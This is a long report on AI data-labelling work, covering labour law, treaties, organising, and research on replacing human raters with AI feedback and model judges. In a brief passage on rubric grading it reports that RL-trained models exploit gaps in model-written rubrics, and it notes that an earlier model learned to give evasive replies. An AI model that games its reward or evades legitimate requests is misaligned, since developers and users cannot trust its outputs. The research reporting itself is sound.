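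California's Private Attorneys General Act lets one worker seek penalties on behalf of colleagues and the state without meeting the requirements for a class action. Duane Morris' *DMCAR Trend #10* describes such suits as among the "most viable workarounds to workplace arbitration agreements". These agreements also don't stop a public authority from suing, because it never signed them. San Francisco's city attorney sued the gig company WorkWhile on behalf of its delivery drivers. The company agreed to pay $4.5 million, including $4.1 million for the drivers, according to the city attorney's *Chiu secures $4.5 million settlement for delivery drivers misclassified by WorkWhile* (2026).

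Democrats in Congress have reintroduced a bill to end mandatory arbitration in employment contracts (Law360, *Dem Bill Would End Forced Arbitration In Workplace Disputes*). Without such a law, White may never get a public ruling on whether Mercor's 30,000 workers are employees.

### The European Union's platform rules

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, presumes that people who work through a platform are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The European Commission estimates that one platform worker in five has the wrong employment status, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

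The directive also covers management by software. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems evaluate them, and only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Platforms must also give workers a private channel to talk and organise. Mercor, by contrast, turned off direct messages when it moved Lindsay's colleagues to a lower-paid project.

Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put these rules into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries listed with *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). The day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. The EU's Court of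 Justice can fine governments for such delays, but a worker generally can't use a directive to sue a private company until the country has passed its own law.

The directive applies to work done in the EU, online or in person, wherever the platform has its headquarters. The Czech draft law, for instance, covers platforms wherever they are incorporated (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*). Outlier workers in Portugal and Germany should therefore benefit once those countries act. A rater in Nairobi wouldn't, even if a European company had ordered the ratings. Raters with an ordinary employment contract don't need the presumption.

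Vendors could still argue that they aren't platforms. Under the directive, a platform must organise individuals' work at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Many vendors use such systems, but they might deny organising work at a customer's request, on the grounds that the customer ordered a dataset and doesn't care who produced it. That argument seems unconvincing when the vendor bills the customer for each person's hours, but more plausible when it sells a finished set of rubrics to several developers.

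Subcontracting can also weaken the rules. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support a ban on subcontracted labour in German food delivery, which would require platforms to employ riders directly. Data vendors also hire through agencies, as GlobalLogic did for Google, and workers may then struggle to establish which company is responsible.

### A treaty on platform work

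The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted a treaty on platform work, Convention No. 193, on June 12, 2026. Delegates approved it by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The American government voted against it.

The treaty applies to online work and to contractors as well as employees. RIPESS (2026), a campaigning network, reads this as including data labelling and content moderation. ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) would change several practices that data workers complain about:

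| Complaint | What a country that ratifies must require |
|---|---|
| A contract calls the worker a contractor | Classification based mainly on the facts of the work |
| A vendor withholds pay or closes an account after an automated decision | A review if the worker asks for one, with "appropriate human involvement" |
| Software monitors or scores people without their knowledge | Information about it before they start |
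| Several companies share control | A division of responsibility between platforms and intermediaries |

In its main compromise, the treaty guarantees employees at least the minimum wage but only requires countries to consider extending this to contractors. It also doesn't require a presumption of employment. Jeffrey Vogt of the Solidarity Center, a labour rights group, argues that a country with widespread misclassification could hardly meet its duties without one, though governments may disagree.

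The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and they can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers. It comes into force a year after the second ratification, so it can't take effect before June 2027. It may not cover an outsourcing office where human managers assign the work, because it defines a platform as a company that uses automated decision-making.

### Suing the client in Kenya

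Kenyan employees of an outsourcing firm have rights against that firm, but may find it harder to hold its foreign client responsible. When former Facebook moderators sued Meta and Sama, Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed the cases to continue. The court ruled on jurisdiction and did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong. The ruling matters to data workers because their work also tends to come from foreign clients.

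Freelancers on platforms such as Remotasks are in a weaker position. Kenya's Employment Act protects people who have a contract of service, but platforms' terms generally describe workers as independent contractors. A freelancer would first have to persuade a court that they were an employee despite those terms, possibly in a case against a company with no office in Kenya.

### What workers have gained by organising

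The Alphabet Workers Union accepts employees of Google's vendors as well as Google's own. It campaigned for the search raters who won a raise to $14 an hour in 2023. The following year, workers on Accenture's Google Help team went further by winning a contract that restricts monitoring. They had a single employer and worked on one long-running service, so they could vote as a group and the company couldn't easily replace them all.

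GlobalLogic's raters had several employers and no contract. They used petitions and public letters, which a company can ignore. In September 2025 Wired reported that GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products, some of whom had been campaigning over pay and conditions. Two workers filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organise, alleging that they were dismissed for speaking up. Eidelson's 2025 article describes a complaint that the raters' employer had illegally stopped them from talking about pay. These are allegations, and GlobalLogic had been shrinking the project since January. But whatever the cause of the dismissals, raters who saw organisers lose their jobs had reason to keep quiet.

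Turkopticon let people on Mechanical Turk review their customers without any employer's consent, so that others could avoid the ones who rejected good work. A bad review could drive workers away from a customer, but it couldn't get anyone paid. The reviews lost most of their use when Amazon closed Mechanical Turk.

In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association brings together people from different companies and platforms. It campaigns for better conditions and has a code of conduct. Unlike a collective agreement, such a code binds only companies that accept it, and a vendor that accepted it might lose orders to a cheaper competitor.

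Strikes are rare in this industry. Workers at Covalen, a Dublin company that does content moderation and AI data work for Meta, held one in January 2026 in a dispute over job cuts. They had advantages that most data workers lack, including an employment contract, colleagues in the same city and an established union. But Irish law doesn't oblige an employer to negotiate with a union, and a strike puts less pressure on a company that already plans to cut the jobs.

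### Why it is hard to organise across vendors and borders

Most data workers never meet. They may know their colleagues only as names in Slack, and they lose that contact when the project ends. Katya's first project at Mercor ended two days after she joined. A union drive takes months, so a project might end before the drive has enough members to make a demand.

A boycott is also hard to make work because vendors have so many applicants. Mercor, for example, could have replaced anyone on Lindsay's project who refused the lower rate. Specialists who are harder to replace have more bargaining power, especially when a developer is waiting for a batch of data. But they often have other income and may leave a bad project rather than fight over it.

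A vendor may be unable to grant what workers want, because if a union persuades it to raise pay, the developer can give the next order to another vendor. Workers could put pressure on the developer instead, but confidentiality agreements make that difficult.

National borders make collective action harder. A union in Kenya has no standing to bargain for raters in the Philippines, and employers might respond to a strike in Nairobi by moving the work to Manila. To prevent that, workers in both countries would have to refuse the work together, despite different strike laws and very different costs of living.

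### The case against stricter rules

Many people take this work because it is flexible, and even AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which want stronger rights for data workers, acknowledge that. A vendor that has to pay for waiting time will want to control it. It might hire fewer people, schedule them in fixed shifts and refuse to let them work for competitors. That would suit someone who wants steady hours, but it could exclude a parent who has two hours free on some evenings.

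There is some evidence that reclassification reduces employment. Palagashvili and colleagues at the Mercatus Center, a research group that generally opposes heavy regulation, studied the California law that extended the ABC test in 2020. In a 2024 working paper, they found that self-employment in affected occupations fell by about a tenth and overall employment by about 4%. The pandemic began weeks after the law took effect, which makes the law's impact hard to isolate, and the paper wasn't about data work.

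Employees can have flexible hours. Most respondents to the union survey were already employees, and many of them worked part-time and from home. But employee status does not guarantee good pay, since the part-time employees typically earned less per hour than the contractors.

The risk that work will move is easier to demonstrate. One Mercor project reportedly avoided states with higher minimum wages. Contractors have no right to a minimum wage, so Mercor may have worried that a court would classify its contractors as employees. Whatever the reason, people in those states had less chance of getting the job. Labelling that needs only an internet connection and good English can move abroad just as easily.

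Work also moves when nobody has tightened the rules. Remotasks abruptly stopped operating in Kenya in March 2024. Some jobs, though, are tied to a place. A developer that wants a California lawyer's view of tenancy law can't buy it more cheaply in Manila, so stricter rules in California would be less likely to drive away that job than the job of labelling photographs or short texts.

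## How far automated feedback replaces human raters

Work that can be outsourced to Manila can often be automated too. *AI feedback* means ratings or comparisons that a model produces in place of a person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook that gives prices as of 2026, estimates that one human preference judgement costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and an AI judgement less than a cent. Developers still spend heavily on people, partly because most kinds of automation replace one human task but depend on another.

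### Principles in place of harm labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt at Anthropic to do without one group of raters. The researchers trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without using any human labels for harmfulness. Instead, they wrote a list of about ten principles, which they called a constitution.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered a harmful request, criticised its answer according to one of the principles, and rewrote it. For example, when a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. It then criticised this answer because getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and wrote a new answer advising against it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the revised answers. In the second stage, a model used the principles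 to choose the better answer in each pair, and those choices helped train the reward model.

RLHF typically needed tens of thousands of human labels at the time, so automated feedback saved a lot of work, some of it unpleasant. It also avoided a problem from Anthropic's previous project, in which crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests and the model had learned to give them.

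Plenty of human work remained. The same reward model was still trained on people's comparisons of which responses were more helpful. Crowd workers had written harmful requests used in the training while baiting a model in conversation. They also judged the finished assistant and preferred it to versions trained on human harm labels. The researchers chose the principles themselves, in a way they admit was "fairly ad hoc".

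AI feedback best fits the rater role that Coyne calls extension, where a rater applies the designers' judgement to more cases. It fits Coyne's other roles less well. For example, a model can guess what a community finds offensive, but checking that guess requires asking the community.

### Grading against a rubric

When a developer uses rubrics, people write the criteria and a model can do the grading. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria each. A Gemini model graded the answers during 50 training steps for about $12, which an expert on $50 an hour earns in 14 minutes. The trained model's average score on a separate set of prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. This modest gain is probably a little overstated, because the researchers also used those prompts to pick the best version of the model.

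Developers would save more if models could also write the criteria, but models tend to leave some out. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that, compared with human-written rubrics, model-written ones captured some of the general intent but missed detailed clinical criteria. In an example from *RubricArmor* (2026), a model-written rubric checked only whether an answer named the right capital, so an answer with another factual error got full marks. Models trained with reinforcement learning tend to learn to exploit such gaps, because answers that do so score well.

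A little expert input improves automated feedback. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which includes an experiment on health questions, found that training with model-written rubrics produced better models when the model writing the rubrics was given a reference answer.

Model-written rubrics can also favour model-written text. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model wrote rubrics for judging sections of research papers, and the first versions scored a model's writing above the experts' originals. These rubrics listed every claim and result, so the experts lost points for details they had deliberately left out. The researchers revised the rubric-writing instructions, testing them against a small set of human papers, and the experts scored higher only in the fourth round of revisions. The method needed no human ratings, but it still needed good human writing for comparison.

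### Tests that a program can run

Training AI to program takes less human judgement because software can run the code and check whether it works. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), contrasts this with financial analysis and advertising copy, which have no objective test. AI companies responded by paying professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work in their fields looks like. The success of automatic checks in programming therefore increased demand for human criteria in other fields.

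People still have to write the tests or check the ones a model has written, and a program can pass its tests and still be too messy for a colleague to maintain. Software could check that an answer to the tenant's question about the deposit mentions location, but not whether the advice was sound.

### Copying a stronger model

A developer can replace the people who write demonstrations by having a stronger model write them, as many open projects do. This is less useful to the company that already has the strongest model.

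Such a company might try to train a model on its own judgements. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested a version of this with preference labels. They trained a reward model on labels from GPT-4o, then repeatedly retrained it on the labels that best matched its own scores. Without human corrections, its accuracy on assistant conversations rose from 75.0% to 75.7% after five rounds. Newer models might do better, and an automatic check can supply the outside information this experiment lacked. But on tasks without such a check, a model's own judgements seem to be a poor way to find its mistakes.

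### The same money spent on people or models

Most comparisons of human and AI data use the same number of examples of each, which hides the difference in price. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the two at equal budgets.

The researchers priced a human comparison at $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid crowd workers. For the synthetic data, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote the conversations and two possible replies. A larger model then voted 32 times on which reply was better, with the order shuffled so that it couldn't just favour the first. Each synthetic example cost about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries. $1,000 bought 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness.

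The researchers trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, first by supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. A separate model judged how often their answers beat a reference answer. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. Most of the gain came from the first few hundred dollars spent, after which results levelled off or got worse.

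Human data became competitive with synthetic data only at a budget of $13,000. At that level, two of the three models beat their best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summaries. Llama 3.1's summaries, for example, won 59% of comparisons after training on $13,000 of human data and 72% at the best synthetic budget. Mixing the two kinds of data gave win rates of 52% to 56%. A small amount of human data could make a model worse. Qwen 2.5's win rate on summaries fell from 41% before training to 20% after training on 230 human examples, and it took about 6,000 examples to recover.

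The case for synthetic data looks strong for someone training a small model on a small budget. The $1.30 estimate may even understate the cost of human data, because one of the human datasets, HelpSteer3, needed several raters for each pair. But the price of synthetic data leaves out any human work that went into training the models that produced it.

The study is less informative about the leading developers. To them $13,000 is almost nothing, perhaps enough for seven expensive tasks in a simulated work environment. They care more about how good a model can eventually get than about which data is cheaper at first, and human data was still improving the models at the largest budget. The textbook describes human data as noisy but low in bias. Collecting more labels reduces noise but not bias, which may be one reason the synthetic results levelled off. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that extra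 synthetic examples added little because they all came from the same two models.

Human data can also be poor. One dataset in the study inferred preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and training on it made every model worse.

### Sending people only the hard cases

A developer can use a model to label the easy comparisons and people to label the rest. In the main experiment in *RLTHF*, GPT-4o first labelled every pair of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on the labels. If the reward model scored the rejected answer far above the preferred one, software reversed the label. People then labelled some of the pairs whose scores were closer. The researchers trained a new reward model on the corrected data and repeated the process.

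People labelled only 6% of the assistant conversations and 7% of the summaries. Xu and colleagues then trained language models on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of the starting model:

| Source of labels | Wins on conversations | Wins on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
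| GPT-4o, with people labelling hard pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People alone | 55.7% | 60.2% |

GPT-4o's labels made the model no better at conversation, but on summaries they were almost as good as human labels. Human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped much less than the same number on hard pairs.

The "human" labels came from existing datasets and may have been unusually clean. The hybrid reward model matched 89.6% of the labels in the conversation dataset, but raters on the project that produced it reportedly agreed with each other only 63% of the time. Two raters agree that often if each sides with the majority on about 76% of pairs, so even a perfect predictor of the majority would match only 76% of one rater's labels. Ordinary raters might therefore need to label more than 6% to get the same result.

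It can also matter whom a developer asks, because a model predicts some people's preferences better than others'. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, give priority to a chosen group and to people whose preferences the model represents badly. Using true labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. The experiment used invented profiles with synthetic preferences, so it tests the method but doesn't show how much real raters would add. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a human-labelled sample to correct for systematic differences between a model's preferences and people's.

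### Where model judges go wrong

A *model judge* is a language model that grades or compares answers. To test its reliability, researchers have people judge a sample of the same answers, then check whether the model agrees with each person about as often as the people agree with each other.

*Human or Synthetic?* compared its AI judge with two of its researchers on 50 helpfulness comparisons. The researchers agreed with each other on 80%, and the judge agreed with one on 72% and the other on 76%. These results are reassuring, but with only 50 comparisons, the true rate behind a measured 72% could easily be anywhere from 60% to 84%. Consistency is much easier to measure but is weaker evidence of accuracy. The model that labelled the paper's synthetic helpfulness data gave the same verdict 92% of the time when asked again, but a model that was consistently wrong could do the same.

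A model judge can agree with human reviewers on average and still make serious errors. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, the model judge's marks were on average within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' marks. *BenGER* also tested whether a judge could replace an expert, with a pass mark of 0.5. As a judge, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on answers written by people and zero on answers written by models. This is a problem for training, because in reinforcement learning a model writes every answer that the judge grades.

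Automated judges' errors also differ from task to task. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy, GPT-5.4 was too generous. It gave answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while people gave 1.24, and agreement was low (κ = 0.144). The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which concerns legal questions, was too strict. It agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, rejected 10.8% that people had accepted, and accepted 0.9% that people had rejected. Making every judge stricter would worsen the second problem, so a developer needs people to check the judge again on each new kind of task.

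Model judges can work well under the right conditions. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that models marked Estonian exam essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters, though it recommends that people keep responsibility for the final mark. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that a rubric written for the specific task does the most to bring model marks closer to human marks. Since 2025, legal tests have increasingly had an expert write the rubric and a model apply it, but researchers often do little to check the model's marks against people's.

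Experts therefore do less grading and more writing and checking. Foody said on Conversations with Tyler that Mercor also uses models to review experts' work, which helps the company notice when someone is tired or not trying.

### Is the work disappearing?

Some workers have good reason to think so, like the linguist whose project ended after the model became hard to stump. In October 2025, Tyler Cowen asked Foody when Cass Sunstein, a prominent legal scholar, would be unable to stump the best models. Foody thought it might take two or three years before Sunstein needed a week to find a mistake, while Cowen guessed six months.

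Vendor closures are weaker evidence of replacement. Amazon has shut Mechanical Turk. Sama, which once labelled violent text for OpenAI, is winding down and selling its assets, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. Sama blames lawsuits, and neither closure shows that AI feedback replaced the workers.

Meanwhile, other vendors are growing fast. Handshake's gross annualised revenue from AI training has nearly reached $1 billion, up from $5 million to $10 million a year earlier, two people familiar with its finances told The Information. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is looking for customers there, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The six largest Chinese AI developers already spend about $500 million a year with American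 data-labelling companies, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

Both sets of reports can be accurate, because developers hire for each skill only briefly. Suppose a developer hires 1,000 chemists for three months, then 1,500 lawyers, then 2,000 accountants, all at the same pay. Its quarterly spending has doubled, but 2,500 chemists and lawyers are out of work. A journalist who interviewed the chemists would hear that there was no more work, while an investor would see a vendor whose sales had doubled.

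Better models can also make each task more expensive, as they did with the linguist's rubrics. If a rubric takes three times as long to write, a developer that wants the same number of rubrics has to pay for three times as many hours, until it decides that the model's remaining mistakes aren't worth paying to fix.

A vendor's revenue can grow faster than its workers' earnings. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Mercor expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Contractors would then get at most 44%, so Mercor's revenue could grow by half without its contractors as a group earning any more.

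### Training a replacement

Katya blamed ChatGPT for the loss of her old work, and she immediately saw the irony when a company invited her to train a model to do that work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's report lists training AI to automate jobs among the risks of AI systems.

Workers could lose both their usual work and the work of training models. A model that learns to write marketing copy may reduce the demand for copywriters, and once it writes well enough, the developer no longer needs copywriters to train it. Foody's remarks to Cowen support part of this argument. He said that people would increasingly "do things once", teaching a model a task that it could then repeat for everyone. This benefits the developer but gives the expert no reason to expect a second project on the same task.

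Vendors reply that there will always be more to teach models. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. He points to more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with workflows that nobody has tested a model on, and to companies that want AI agents to follow their own procedures. He also expects new jobs in building simulated work environments. In the 2025 interview, he said it wouldn't surprise him if most high-end knowledge workers were training models within five years.

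Foody wrote the article to announce a $750 million investment in Mercor, so some optimism is natural, but his point about untested work is reasonable. Developers moved from rating chat replies to writing rubrics and then to building whole artificial companies, and each change created new kinds of jobs. Still, 800 occupations won't necessarily produce 800 projects, because someone has to think a task is worth automating, and a model that has learned accounting may need much less help with auditing.

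Foody also told Advisor Perspectives that Mercor plans to grow its contractor base "by many orders of magnitude". Growth of three orders of magnitude would take it from 30,000 contractors to 30 million. The column describes AI training as a clear example of new work created by AI, but raises the question of whether that work will last.

Krista Pawloski, the former Mechanical Turk worker, argues in her In These Times essay *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* that the human labour behind AI could also be used to halt it. That would work only while developers still need the labour.

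The textbook predicts that AI feedback will never fully replace human data, even for evaluation. That may be right, but the number of jobs could still be small, because a developer could always need human judgement and get all of it from a few hundred experts.

Revenue can't settle the question either. The most useful figure would be total paid hours across all the main vendors, broken down by field and task type. If the total kept rising as individual fields came and went, the vendors' account would look right for the workforce as a whole, though not necessarily for any one worker. If hours fell even as vendors entered new fields, the work would be disappearing. It would also help to know how many people get another project within, say, six months, and whether developers return to a field when models move on to longer tasks.

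To test whether workers are training their own replacements, researchers would also need to track jobs in the professions themselves, comparing fields in which developers had bought a lot of training data with similar fields in which they had bought little. Confidentiality agreements make that difficult because outsiders seldom know which fields those are, although the vendors do, and Mercor already has a log of the hours worked.
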